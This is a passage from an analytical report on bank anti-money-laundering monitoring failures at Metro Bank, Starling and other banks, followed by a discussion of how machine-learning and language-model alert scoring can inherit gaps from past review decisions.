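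In September 2017, two years after it corrected the code error, the bank began matching every large machine deposit with its threshold report and reviewing the discrepancies weekly. That check would have caught the original fault. The bank also began monitoring its monthly total of threshold reports, which ranged from 60,000 to 80,000. That would probably have missed the fault, because only about 1,600 reports a month were missing on average.

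The bank also now checks every week for blank account types. This should prevent a repeat of the fault, but the Financial Crime Platform holds several hundred data fields, and any other field that a rule depends on needs a similar check.

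## Metro Bank and Starling Bank: monitoring with missing data

Two British banks also ran software that worked as configured, but on incomplete data. Metro Bank's monitoring system rejected more than 60 million transactions, mostly because it had no record of the accounts they belonged to. Starling Bank's sanctions screening checked individual customers against only about one in 80 of the people on the British sanctions list. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British banks' controls against financial crime, fined both banks in autumn 2024. Both settled early for a 30% discount, so no tribunal tested the findings.

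### Metro's missing account records

Metro switched on its automated monitoring system on 6 June 2016, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on the bank. A separate database, which held a nearly live copy of the bank's data, sent the system customer, account and transaction records. The system accepted an account only if it already had the customer's record, and a transaction only if it already had the account's. This rule was sensible, because the system couldn't assess a payment well without linking it to a customer.

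A date error caused the data feed to leave out accounts that customers opened and used on the same day. The record for such an account carried a timestamp one day after the processing day, but the program that compiled the feed searched for a timestamp one day before the processing day. The program still sent the customer's details and the transactions.

Suppose a customer opens an account on Monday and pays in £3,000 that afternoon. The monitoring system receives a record of the payment, finds no account with that number and rejects the record. It does the same with every later payment until a change to the account record causes the database to send the account record again. If the customer had waited until Tuesday to pay in the money, the system would have monitored the account normally.

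Metro first thought each monitoring gap ended on the first day without a transaction. It learned only after 2020 that the gap lasted until the next update to the account record. The error affected 166,358 accounts and about 280 transactions per account, so many accounts probably went unmonitored for months.

| June 2016 to December 2020 | Transactions | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the monitoring system | 1,008 million | £675.8 billion |
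| Rejected | 60.5 million (6.0%) | £51.3 billion (7.6%) |
| Rejected because of the timestamp error | at least 46.7 million | £31.6 billion |
| Rejected because of that error or other data faults | 13.8 million | £19.7 billion |

Metro can't tell how much of the last group was caused by the timestamp error and how much by other faults, such as customer records without a postcode. The FCA thinks the timestamp error was probably the main cause, because rejected transactions fell from 1,352,665 in July 2019, the month Metro fixed the error, to 438 in August.

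### What junior staff noticed

The rejected records went into folders the bank called "Bad Data". IT staff had warned before the launch that Metro would need a way to deal with them, but the bank set one up only for customer records, and nobody had the job of dealing with rejected accounts or transactions. The team responsible for customer records could correct only about a third of them. Most of the others came from a division that served pension providers, wealth managers and other intermediaries, and the team had no access to that division's records.

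In 2017 employees raised the problem with a senior member of the committee that oversaw financial crime. The committee discussed it in January 2018 and agreed to a review. But someone removed the review from the final minutes on the grounds that there was "no context" and that staff had not yet substantiated the concern, even though the review was meant to provide that context and evidence. With no action on record, the committee did not return to the subject until April 2019.

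A group of mostly less senior staff wrote two papers in April 2018. In one, they warned that nobody compared the full lists of customers, accounts and transactions in the bank's records with those in the monitoring system, so a record that did not leave the database "may fail silently". This accurately described the timestamp error, which nobody had yet found.

The papers also showed that the system was missing only 0.48% of customers but had rejected 10.8% of transactions in March 2018. Faulty customer records could explain the gap only if those few customers were far more active than the rest, so something else was probably blocking the transactions.

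Besides the timestamp error, the feed contained Metro's internal bookkeeping entries, which needed no monitoring. The system rejected thousands of these every day because the internal accounts they belonged to had been deliberately left out of the feed. These entries inflated the total number of rejections, which was alarming but hard to interpret. The second staff paper put the share of rejected transactions at about 26%, and a consultant's report in March 2019 put it at about 20%. The FCA's figure, which covers only customer transactions over the whole period, is 6.0%.

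An inflated figure like this can make a real problem easier to dismiss, because anyone who looks in the folder finds mostly harmless entries. Metro didn't remove those entries from the feed until 14 December 2020.

Another committee, the operations risk board, ranked the rejected data fifth among its top risks in May 2018 and fourth in July. It then asked a junior member to ask a senior colleague who should manage the risk. In August the board stopped tracking the matter because the junior member was moving to another team. Metro has no formal record that the employee raised it with the senior colleague.

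### A count that would have matched

Metro found the error on 17 April 2019 while testing an upgrade to its core banking system. It told the FCA in May and fixed the error on 21 July. It also checked the full list of accounts in its database against the monitoring system, which was missing about 238,000 of them. Most were missing because of the timestamp error, and almost all the rest had never had a transaction.

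Metro had gone three years without this reconciliation, and it still didn't make it routine. In 2020 it ran three separate checks on customer or account records and none on transactions. From 17 December 2020, the database sent daily record counts with its files, and staff received an email if the number of records sent differed from the number accepted plus the number rejected.

The FCA treats that day as the start of effective reconciliation at Metro. But the count, as the notice describes it, would not have flagged the timestamp error. For example, a hypothetical bank might have 1,000 new accounts, 100 of which customers used on the day they opened them.

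| Invented example | In the bank's records | Sent | Accepted | Rejected | Does the count match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 0 | Yes |
| Transactions | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | Yes |

The count leaves out the 100 missing accounts because the database didn't send them. It includes the 500 transactions, but the totals still agree because the system has properly recorded those transactions as rejected. The count can detect records lost in transit, but to find records that were never sent, a bank has to compare its own records with those in the monitoring system, as Metro did in July 2019.

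Someone who looked at the 500 rejections could still have found the problem. Metro had removed the bookkeeping entries by December 2020, so a large number of rejections would have stood out. But someone had to read the figure and ask about it, and no committee received regular reports on rejected data during the period the FCA examined.

### What Metro missed

The monitoring system accepted only transactions with current dates, so Metro had to reproduce its scenarios outside the system and run them on the missing accounts and the same customers' other accounts. A coding error in this look-back review initially left out some of the customers and about a third of the alerts. Metro discovered the error when it audited the review.

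The look-back produced 15,108 alerts and 153 suspicious activity reports, or about one report for every 99 alerts. At U.S. Bank, the review of old transactions produced one report for every 11 alerts. Metro also sent customers 43 notices that it was closing their accounts.

The bank had filed 1,403 reports on customers in the same group before the review. About 90% of all reports on these customers therefore came from other sources, perhaps alerts on their other accounts or staff referrals. This suggests that the timestamp error did less damage than the £51 billion total implies.

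But the evidence for that is limited. The earlier reports may have concerned different transactions, and some customers' behaviour would have been harder to judge years later. The review also used the bank's existing scenarios, so it couldn't find anything those scenarios would have missed. It covered the 46.7 million transactions that Metro could attribute to the timestamp error but not the other 13.8 million, which were on average about twice as large.

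Metro paid £16.7 million. The FCA identified no financial benefit to the bank from the breach, and nothing in the FCA's account suggests that anyone wanted fewer alerts. The look-back alerts average roughly 400 for each month of the error, which would have been extra but not impossible work. The failure began as an accident, and managers then neglected it. They knew the system was rejecting data but not why, and they let the one task that might have revealed the cause disappear from the minutes.

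### Starling's filter on the sanctions list

Starling has no branches, and its customers open and run their accounts on their phones. Its main failure was in screening against the British Treasury's sanctions list.

From 20 July 2017, a setting in Starling's software restricted the comparison to listed individuals with UK citizenship or residence. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Starling, this left 39 of 3,088 names. A new customer whose name and date of birth exactly matched one of the other 3,049 would not have triggered an alert.

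Even at a bank that serves people with British addresses, such a filter can miss relevant names, because the list is based on what the authorities know about a person, which may be out of date. A sanctioned Russian businessman who moves to London and applies for an account may still be listed as a resident of Moscow. The filter would remove his entry and keep those of people whose British connections the authorities already know about.

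In January 2023 Starling's compliance department began a full review of sanctions screening. On 30 January it found that the software had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers since 1 July 2022. The bank corrected the setting within two weeks and rescreened all 3.5 million active customers, which produced about 48,000 alerts. Most must have been false positives, because there were far more alerts than people on the list. Starling found that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account.

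Whether the filter was an accident is less clear. The FCA calls it a "misconfiguration" and treats the bank's breaches as negligent or inadvertent. But the regulator had described almost the same limit in a letter to Starling in March 2021. It wrote that the bank in practice screened customers only against people known to live in the UK or have links to it, although under its policy it should have screened much more broadly. It also noted that Starling accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who had moved to Britain without the authorities' knowledge, and had given little reason for accepting that risk.

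Someone at Starling therefore seems to have known about the restriction and defended it, at least in outline, almost two years before the bank was said to have discovered it. Perhaps nobody realised how few names it left. The FCA doesn't identify who chose the setting or why, and there is no evidence that anyone chose it to avoid 48,000 alerts. The regulator asked the bank to reconsider its policy, but the filter stayed in place through the large expansion of sanctions after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

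Starling also left some international payments unscreened, and it checked the rest with a tool designed for screening customers. A review of almost 4 million past payments took until September 2024 and raised 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments. The review led the bank to report potential sanctions breaches.

### Why no alerts could look like good news

Sanctioned people are rare, so a bank can screen properly for years without finding one. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) includes figures from financial firms of many kinds. Among those that repeatedly screened their customers, 95% had found no true match since 2022. A report of zero matches is therefore normal, and it looks the same whether a bank has no sanctioned customers or its software can't recognise them.

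Zero alerts suggests a fault, because some innocent customers share names with sanctioned people. When Starling rescreened its customers against the full list, it got about 14 alerts for every 1,000 customers. The bank gained an average of roughly 50,000 customers a month between 2017 and 2023. At that pace, screening against the full list would have raised nearly 5,000 alerts about new customers in seven months. Screening against only 39 names should still have raised about 60, if those names were as common among customers as the others on the list.

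These estimates are rough, but well above zero. The FCA blames the filter for the lack of alerts, but doesn't explain why the period without alerts began in July 2022 when the filter dated from 2017. The reviewers may have checked only those seven months, or something else may also have changed.

False positives are a nuisance, but they also show that the software is making comparisons. Starling's system raised none, so it would have received a perfect score from a bank that judged its screening by how few false positives it produced.

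Starling's managers received no regular figures on sanctions alerts, so they may not have noticed that there were none. There is no sign that they welcomed the lack of alerts. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023) describes other firms whose reports to senior managers lacked even the number of alerts. At Starling, a simple monthly chart would have shown alerts staying at zero while the customer base grew.

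The same chart would not have helped Metro. Its system monitored about 94% of transactions and presumably kept raising alerts about them, so the total number of alerts would have looked normal. Only a separate count of alerts for accounts that customers used the day they opened them would have been suspiciously low, and nobody had a reason to make that count before finding the fault.

### What a test with known names would have found

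Starling had no formal method for testing its screening and no record that anyone had ever tested it. An employee could easily have done so by picking a random name from the sanctions list, creating a dummy customer with the same details and checking whether an alert appeared. The filter had excluded 3,049 of the 3,088 names on the list, or 98.7%, so a single test would almost certainly have exposed the fault.

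The choice of name matters, though, because an employee who tested the system with a sanctioned person known to live in London could have received an alert and concluded that everything worked. Similarly, Metro could have exposed its error with a dummy customer who opened an account and made a suspicious payment the same day, but a test using an account opened a week before its first payment would have missed it.

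The FCA now runs such tests on the firms it supervises. In 2023 it reported that some systems raised no alert for certain names on the official list, and that some firms couldn't justify the omissions. Its later tests found several causes. Some software skipped one-word names and names containing a digit. Titles and honorifics could lower the similarity score below the threshold. Some long names exceeded a character limit and failed without an alert. Like Starling, some firms or their suppliers had excluded whole categories of names, and they couldn't always show that senior managers had recently reviewed the decision.

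The FCA reported in 2026 that in tests with exact names, "90% of alerts raised during testing correctly identified the relevant sanctioned party". With slightly altered names, the figure was 75%. Read literally, these are shares of alerts, so they measure precision. The FCA may instead have meant the share of test names that the systems caught, which is recall. The difference matters because Starling's system, which raised no alerts, would have missed many test names and lowered recall without affecting precision.

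### The accounts Starling had agreed not to open

After the FCA found weaknesses in its controls, Starling agreed in September 2021 not to open accounts for customers with a high or higher risk of financial crime until it had improved those controls. The FCA found that the bank nevertheless opened 54,359 accounts for 49,183 such customers between September 2021 and November 2023.

Starling first noticed a problem in July 2022. A control had not updated properly, so 294 people whose accounts the bank had closed over financial crime concerns had opened new ones. The bank had already filed suspicious activity reports on 161 of them. It corrected the control within a day, but a wider review by its compliance staff found thousands more accounts that broke the agreement.

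Starling had introduced controls when the restriction began, but had no formal programme to check that they worked. Consultants later found that senior managers disagreed about who was responsible. The engineers who had to change the software didn't know about the restriction, and the internal auditors learned of it only in late 2022. Some of the information managers received was about how to reduce or remove the restriction rather than whether the bank was obeying it.

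Automated daily checks, fully in place by the end of May 2023, sharply reduced the number of forbidden accounts. April 2024 was the first month without any. The FCA calculated that the bank earned £900,000 from these customers, which it had to give up with interest as part of its £29 million penalty.

### How much growth explains

Between 2017 and 2023, Starling grew from about 43,000 customers to 3.6 million, and its incoming international payments rose from 385 to more than a million. The FCA concluded that the bank's financial crime controls "failed to keep pace with its growth", and Therese Chambers, its joint head of enforcement, called the screening controls "shockingly lax". In the bank's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2025), the chair accepted the findings and repeated an apology to customers.

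Growth made the failures more serious. It also explains some details, such as why Starling screened its existing customers only once every 14 days, an interval left over from when it was smaller. Growth also made a lack of alerts more suspicious. By the same rough estimate as before, screening 43,000 customers against 39 names would have raised about seven alerts, so almost no alerts was unremarkable in 2017, but it should have prompted questions once the bank had 3.5 million customers.

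But the filter dates from July 2017, when the bank was tiny, so growth did not create it. A slow-growing bank with the same setting would have missed the same 3,049 names. Growth also doesn't explain why nobody told the engineers about the restriction. It may have contributed indirectly, since the consultants found that the financial crime team was understaffed and senior managers lacked experience, but the notice doesn't separate these effects.

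Monzo, another British app-based bank, grew from about 600,000 customers in 2018 to over 5.8 million in 2022. It also repeatedly broke a restriction on high-risk customers, according to the FCA, which again concluded that controls had not kept up with growth. This second case makes a link between fast growth and weak controls somewhat more plausible. However, the FCA had chosen to review this kind of bank partly because of concerns about how quickly such banks opened accounts, and neither case includes a comparison with banks that grew slowly.

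Starling was still formally under its restriction in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Starling Blames Interest Rate Headwinds as Revenues Drop 6%*. It had finished its repairs and expected to begin talks with the regulator about lifting the restriction.

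## Machine learning that ranks or closes alerts

At the six banks, most missed cases resulted from a limit, a rule or a data fault that someone could in principle have looked up. Banks now also use machine learning to decide which customers and alerts analysts should review. The software works out its own scoring formula from past examples, which come from earlier monitoring, so gaps in the old system can carry over into the new one.

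### From past alerts to a score

A bank that wants to score its alerts starts with several years of closed alerts. For each one, it collects what it knew at the time, such as the amounts, the number of people paying in, the age of the account and any earlier alerts. It then labels the alert 1 if the analysts filed a suspicious activity report and 0 if they closed it without filing. A training algorithm adjusts a scoring formula until alerts labelled 1 tend to score high and the rest low. The bank tests the formula on alerts it kept out of the training and, if the scores still match the labels well, applies it to new alerts.

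The mildest use of the score is to order the queue so that analysts open the highest-scoring alerts first. They still label every alert if they reach the end of the queue. If they never do, the ranking works like U.S. Bank's quota. A bank can also delay low-scoring alerts until the customer does something else unusual, or let the software close them without review. No person labels an alert that the software closes, but if the bank records it as "closed, no report", the model will next be trained on its own guess as if it were an analyst's finding.

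Even with careful records, the model estimates something other than what the bank wants to know. If $x$ stands for everything the bank knows about a customer's activity, the score is roughly

$$s(x)\approx P(\text{reported}\mid x,\ \text{reviewed}),\qquad\text{while the bank wants}\qquad P(\text{criminal}\mid x).$$

Analysts report some innocent customers and clear some guilty ones, so their decisions are imperfect labels for crime. ING's staff dismissed 49 alerts about one company almost without investigation, and a model trained on those files would have had 49 examples of apparently innocent behaviour. In *AMLgentex*, a project with the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025) point out that reports often contain unverified or subjective suspicions. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) warns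 that the labels for unreported activity in particular may be noisy or incomplete.

Insurers have the same problem. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026) studies money laundering through insurance claims, using labels from limited internal investigations without systematic feedback from the authorities. Models trained only on the laundering cases were the worst at ranking claims. They improved when the researchers counted every investigated claim, including suspected fraud, as a positive example. The extra examples evidently helped, although the added label meant only that someone had chosen to investigate.

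### Selective labels

The word "reviewed" in the formula causes a separate problem, even if analysts never make a mistake. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes it using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. The judge chooses whom to release, so the released defendants are not a random sample, and a model that does well on them may do badly on the defendants the judge kept in jail.

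Contraction, a method for comparing a model with human judges, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Researchers start with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, since their outcomes are known. The model selects which of them to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the researchers compare how many of the defendants released by the model and by the stricter judge failed to appear. A bank could try something similar if it had once used looser thresholds for some customers, but not if it always applied the same scenarios to everyone, because it would have no equivalent of the lenient judge's cases.

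Banks also get weaker labels than courts do. A court can see whether a released defendant returns, but an alert review ends in an analyst's opinion, and the bank may never learn whether it was right. Card fraud is easier to label because cardholders usually complain about fraudulent payments the bank missed. Money laundering has no direct victim and can therefore go undetected for longer, as *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) notes.

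### A pattern that never raised an alert

At an invented bank, three groups of customers show behaviour that might indicate laundering: large cash deposits, transfers to high-risk countries, and large numbers of small phone payments. The bank's scenarios cover only the first two. To keep the example simple, its analysts never make mistakes. The bank trains a model on all its customers and labels as innocent every customer it has not reported.

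| Invented example | Customers | Laundering | Reviewed | Reported | Score learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cash deposits | 6,000 | 600 | 6,000 | 600 | 10% |
| Transfers to high-risk countries | 4,000 | 200 | 4,000 | 200 | 5% |
| Many small phone payments | 5,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Each year, 10% of the customers with many phone payments are launderers, the same share as among those with large cash deposits. But the model gives the customers with many phone payments a score of zero. If the bank reviews everyone who scores above 4%, its analysts will review the same two groups the next year and again learn nothing about the phone-payment group. The model will then have twice as much data that seems to show phone payments are harmless. If this data had come from real reviews, the bank could have been 95% confident after one year that fewer than 0.06% of these customers were launderers,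 and after two years that fewer than 0.03% were.

An ordinary test would not reveal this, because all 800 known cases score above the threshold. The model appears to have a recall of 100%, but it catches 800 of 1,300 launderers, or 62%. Suppose the bank then raises the threshold to 6%. The workload falls by 40% and precision rises from 8% to 10%, but the transfers drop out of review too. Recall falls to 46%, and all future labels will come from cash deposits.

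The bank could instead train the model only on reviewed alerts. The score for phone payments would then depend on which reviewed customers happened to resemble this group. If those customers were mostly busy shops whose alerts analysts had rightly closed, the score would again be low.

Information from outside can break the loop. If the police ask about 25 of the phone-payment customers and the bank reports them, the group's score rises to 0.5%. That is still far below the threshold, so customers in the group will still not be reviewed unless the model finds something that distinguishes those 25 from the rest. Reviewing some low-scoring customers at random would also supply labels. Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, found that in a simple version of the problem, the best policy is to start with a lenient threshold and tighten it as labels accumulate. A bank that uses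 its first model to cut reviews sharply starts with a strict threshold instead.

Standard statistical methods for adjusting a biased sample often fail here, even when the data include everything the human decision-makers knew, according to the 2018 paper *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. One such method gives extra weight to reviewed cases that resemble the unreviewed ones, but the example has no reviewed phone-payment cases to weight. The paper proposes using decisions on which experts consistently agree. That could work for ordinary salary payments, which experienced analysts would all ignore. It would have been a mistake at U.S. Bank, which lacked the staff to review some alerts and whose own tests kept finding reportable activity among them.

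### What learned models can find

The case for learned models is still strong, because fixed rules have large gaps. A typical scenario checks a few conditions, and a launderer who stays just within each limit raises no alert. A model can combine many weak signals. If it scores every customer, not only those who have already raised an alert, it can also flag people whom no scenario covers. In the example, some phone-payment launderers might use the same devices as customers the bank had reported over cash deposits. A model with device data could then raise the launderers' scores before anyone had reviewed a phone payment.

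A digital bank in Hong Kong found a pattern of this kind in its customers' identification photos. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, describes the system in *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026). The bank's staff studied a real case of a mule account, which criminals use to move money under another person's name, noticed features in the photos that might recur, and trained models to look for them. The same unknown person appeared in the photos of several account holders, and in one instance details such as similar furniture or a similar vehicle pointed to a syndicate behind more than 200 accounts. A rule about payment amounts could not have found these links. The bank detected 30% more mule accounts and had 25% fewer transaction alerts, which it largely attributes to turning criminals away before they could open an account.

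Some models need no labels. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), used one to help choose which private customers' files to examine at the online bank bunq, according to *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025). This method, an isolation forest, repeatedly splits customers at random values, such as a certain monthly turnover. An unusual customer ends up alone after only a few splits. The method doesn't use past analysts' decisions, so it avoids the feedback loop, but unusual customers are often innocent. DNB's examiners made the final selection themselves, and they chose business customers by hand because those were too varied for the method.

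How much a model can add also depends on its place in the process. *Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (2026) proposes using a learned system as a second stage that works through the signals from a rule-based first stage. The paper warns that relying too heavily on "aggressive automation" without human checks could increase a bank's risk of fines. In a chain like this, the recall of the whole is the product of the two stages:

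$$\text{recall}_{\text{total}}=\text{recall}_{\text{rules}}\times\text{recall}_{\text{model}}.$$

A model that ranks or closes alerts can save analysts a lot of work, but it can't recover activity that the alert rules missed. If the rules catch 40% of reportable activity and the model forwards 95% of that to analysts, the bank catches 38%.

### HSBC's figures

The best-known deployment is at HSBC, which developed its system with Google and piloted it in 2021. The research firm Celent says the model is HSBC's primary monitoring system, so it isn't limited to alerts from older rules. In *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*, HSBC reports that the system finds two to four times as much financial crime as before, with 60% fewer false positives. Google Cloud's *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC* reports that it finds twice as much in commercial banking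 and almost four times as much in retail. HKMA gives the same ranges for an unnamed global bank whose system has the same name as HSBC's, and adds that investigations take about half as long.

These are impressive results if the comparison was fair. Östman and colleagues cite industry figures that put false positives at 90% to 98% of alerts from rule-based systems. Suppose the old system raised 10,000 alerts, of which 500 led to reports. With 60% fewer false positives and twice as many reports, the new one would raise 4,800 alerts and produce 1,000 reports, so precision would rise from 5% to 21%.

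The figures also put an upper limit on the old retail system's recall, even though nobody knows how much crime there was. If both systems faced the same amount of crime, recall rose by the same factor as the number of cases found. Since recall can't exceed 100%, an almost fourfold rise would mean that the old system caught at most about a quarter of reportable activity. The new system's recall is still unknown, because the rise could have been from 5% to 20% or from 25% to almost 100%.

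HKMA doesn't estimate the missed cases or explain how the bank made the comparison. Google's product page, *Anti Money Laundering AI*, attributes the figures to HSBC's own measurements. The sources also vary in whether they describe the gain as "financial crime", "suspicious activity" or reports. In *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O'Donogue, 2025), HSBC's head of financial crime risk models says the bank found more than twice as many suspicious activity reports as it had under its rules. Better detection would produce that increase, but so would a lower standard for filing. Investigators with fewer false alarms to clear might also have built stronger cases from the same evidence.

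The new system can also miss cases that the old one caught, even if it finds twice as many in total. If the old system found 500 cases and the new one finds 1,000, the new set might include only 350 of the original 500. The other 150 would now go unnoticed, and they might all involve the same laundering method. HKMA notes that the bank had to show several regulators that detection would be at least as good as before. To rule out such gaps, the bank would have to compare the two systems separately for each type of crime.

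In the article on Google Cloud's site, HSBC writes that the model recognises suspicious activity "without us telling it what to look for". The bank doesn't have to write rules, but it does supply examples. According to the HKMA, the model is trained on the bank's historical financial crime data and uses records of prior suspicious activity.

HKMA also describes a regional bank that uses machine learning to rank the alerts from its existing rules before another model scores the customer as a whole. The bank says it aimed mainly to improve detection rather than efficiency, but HKMA gives no figures for either.

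### Tests on simulated crime

Researchers can measure recall properly in simulated data because they know which accounts launder money. Östman and colleagues simulated 100,000 accounts at 12 banks, including 1,850 that took part in laundering. All the models did worse with fewer labels. The best ones, which analysed the network of payments between accounts, also gained the most from extra labels. With 60% of the labels, average precision was close to 15% at settings that caught more than 60% of the launderers. That is far better than picking accounts at random, which would find a launderer about once in 54 tries, but roughly six in seven flagged accounts would still be innocent.

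In another experiment, the simulated launderers changed their methods halfway through. Models trained on the first half did worse as the new methods appeared, then recovered for a while before declining again. The researchers attribute the recovery to patterns that the old and new schemes shared. The new schemes began with many accounts paying one, or one paying many, and the old schemes had included both. A model can therefore detect some methods it wasn't trained on if they partly resemble the old ones. Unlike real launderers, the simulated ones did not react to being caught.

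*KONTOGRAPH* (2026) simulates both criminal payments and the labels investigators give them. Only 14.5% of the criminal payments receive a confirmed label, and the more evasive schemes are confirmed about half as often as the standard ones. This can distort comparisons between models. Suppose one model catches 100 standard crimes and another catches 100 evasive ones, and investigators confirm 16 of the first group and 8 of the second. The second model appears half as good, although both caught the same number. A bank that chooses models by confirmed cases will tend to prefer those that catch unsophisticated criminals. The paper acknowledges that its own ranking of models has this bias. Its test data also had only 44 confirmed cases, too few to distinguish models of similar quality.

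A large cut in alerts may mainly reflect a poor baseline. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compares a learned model with a set of rules at a hypothetical volume of payments. The model would raise about 255 alerts a day, enough work for 12 to 14 analysts. The rules would raise about 533,000, enough for nearly 30,000 analysts at the paper's assumed 20 minutes per alert. No company would run such rules, so the 2,000-fold reduction doesn't show how much work a real bank would save. The paper presents the model as a way to find the alerts most likely to be laundering, not as a way of "finding most laundering". Under its proposal, tips, shared intelligence and audits would be expected to recover the rest.

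### Language models as reviewers

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can do more of the analyst's job because they can read a customer's file and write out the reasons for a decision. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) built a system that sorts alerts into three groups: dismiss, monitor or escalate. It retrieves relevant transactions, customer details and bank policies, and the model must cite them for each claim. The system then changes a key fact, for example by removing a payment to a high-risk customer, and checks whether the decision and the reasons change accordingly.

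On synthetic data, this system did better overall than rules, conventional machine learning and simpler uses of language models. Its citations were valid 98% of the time, but a model can quote the file accurately and still wrongly dismiss an alert. Its F1 score for escalating alerts, which combines precision and recall, was 0.62. A system could get that score while missing half of the alerts it should escalate, if 82% of the alerts it did escalate were the right ones.

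The system can also retrieve earlier cases and the bank's decisions on them. Past mistakes can therefore influence a language model even if nobody has trained it on the bank's alerts. If such a model had looked up the company at ING, it could have found dozens of earlier dismissals and accurately cited them as a reason to dismiss the next alert.

The regional bank in HKMA's account is testing an AI agent that writes investigation reports. HSBC plans to use generative AI and agents against financial crime and expects to intervene twice as fast when it detects a risk. That forecast does not cover how many cases the agents would miss.

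### bunq and the Dutch central bank

The closest thing to an enforcement case about machine learning is DNB's long dispute with bunq. In 2019 DNB ordered the bank to change its customer checks. In October 2022 the Netherlands' highest economic administrative court accepted bunq's method of establishing why customers wanted an account, but found that the bank had failed to investigate the source of some customers' money, according to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*. bunq presented the ruling as a victory for machine learning over relying on what customers say about themselves. But the court was deciding what DNB could demand and what it had proved, so the ruling is little evidence of how much laundering bunq's software caught.

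In May 2025 DNB fined bunq €2.6 million over four high-risk customers whom the bank had monitored poorly between January 2021 and May 2022. bunq objected, arguing that its combination of rules and machine learning had made monitoring more effective, that no system is watertight, and that it could reduce missed cases only by accepting more false positives. DNB rejected the objection in its *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025).

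That is true of moving a threshold, but a bank can also improve the system itself. One of the four customers was a girl under 18 whose account raised no alerts, although DNB considered the number and volume of transactions implausible for a minor. bunq investigated only after an outside warning about possible dating fraud, and later developed extra monitoring rules for minors. Such rules can catch an account like hers with few additional false positives, because they apply different standards to a small group of customers.

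DNB agreed that no system can catch everything. bunq defended its monitoring by citing how many alerts it had raised and reviewed and how many reports it had filed, but DNB objected that the law concerned the quality of the monitoring. Analysts had often closed alerts without giving a reason, or with an unconvincing one. Such closures would also make poor training labels. bunq appealed to the courts in November 2025, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025).

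DNB concluded that the monitoring process as a whole had failed, which doesn't establish whether the rules or the machine-learning part missed the girl's account. Regulators also didn't trace the failures at the six banks to a model's training. U.S. Bank's Security Blanket scored customers by how unusual their behaviour was, but the harm came from the quota. None of these cases shows a learned model causing a bank to miss crime, though there may be cases elsewhere that do.

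The lack of a case is only weak evidence that such models are safe. U.S. Bank limited its alerts for about ten years before its regulator established what it was doing, and HSBC began its pilot only in 2021. A gap in what a model has learned to flag would also be harder to prove. Investigators at the six banks found memos about staffing, lists of excluded countries and folders of rejected records. If a model gives a pattern a low score because nobody ever reviewed it, there may be no such document, since nobody decided to leave the pattern out. The lack of a case does count a little against the idea that learned models have already failed on the scale of TD Bank, where police investigations kept leading back to the bank.

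## How the trade-offs arose in the six banks

Managers at U.S. Bank, ING and TD Bank limited detection to fit a budget or a workload. The main failures at the Commonwealth Bank, Metro Bank and Starling were errors, which lasted because managers could not see them in the figures they watched.

| Bank and failure | Goal | Measure or limit that guided decisions | Who optimized | Loss | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
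| U.S. Bank: alert caps | Report suspicious activity | Alerts its investigators could handle | Compliance managers and the tuning committee | Reportable activity just outside the caps | Compliance managers, from their own tests |
| ING: daily limits | Report unusual transactions | Alerts its staff could handle | Unnamed people who set the limits | An unknown number of signals | Some staff; senior managers only in part |
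| TD: excluded payments, one-way tuning | Report suspicious activity | A flat budget and the number of false positives | Executives who approved budgets and changes | Monitoring of 92% of transactions, and alerts on many risky countries | Staff and several executives |
| Commonwealth Bank: new code, blank field | Report large cash deposits and monitor every account | None that favoured the errors | Nobody | 53,506 timely reports and some monitoring of 778,370 accounts | An analyst saw the code in 2013 but not what it meant; an employee found the blanks in 2014 |
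| Metro: timestamp error | Monitor customers' transactions | None that favoured the error | Nobody | Monitoring of at least 46.7 million transactions | Staff knew of rejected data by 2017, but not the cause until 2019 |
| Starling: sanctions filter | Screen customers against the whole list | Perhaps a policy of checking only people with British links | Unclear | Screening against 3,049 of 3,088 names | Someone apparently knew of the restriction by 2021 |

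This division depends on what people decided, because the effects look much alike. Starling's filter spared its analysts about 48,000 alerts, and Metro's timestamp error spared its analysts roughly 400 a month, so grouping the banks only by reduced workload would put both with U.S. Bank. Documents from U.S. Bank, ING and TD tie detection to staffing or cost, but the regulators describe nothing similar at Metro or behind the Commonwealth Bank's two errors. Starling is harder to place because the FCA gives no reason for the choice of filter. If someone there chose it to save work, it belongs with ING's daily limits.

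A bank can also have both deliberate and accidental failures. TD left out whole types of payment on purpose, but the wrong country code on its wires was an accident. The Commonwealth Bank chose its policy against repeat reports, but its code error was accidental.

The banks also differed in what people knew and who heard about it. At U.S. Bank, members of the tuning committee discussed the risk that the OCC would take action over numerical limits, according to the Department of Justice. When the new anti-money-laundering officer emailed the former chief compliance officer about the gap in monitoring Western Union transfers, the former chief dismissed the concerns and scolded his colleague for putting them in writing. At ING, the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service found that senior managers rarely heard about problems that ground-level employees knew about. When warnings did reach senior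 managers, including some from the central bank, the managers handed the work back down and didn't check properly that anyone had done it.

### Underfunding as a simpler explanation

U.S. Bank, ING and TD spent too little on compliance, and some officers at U.S. Bank hid the results. One could describe these failures without any theory of proxies.

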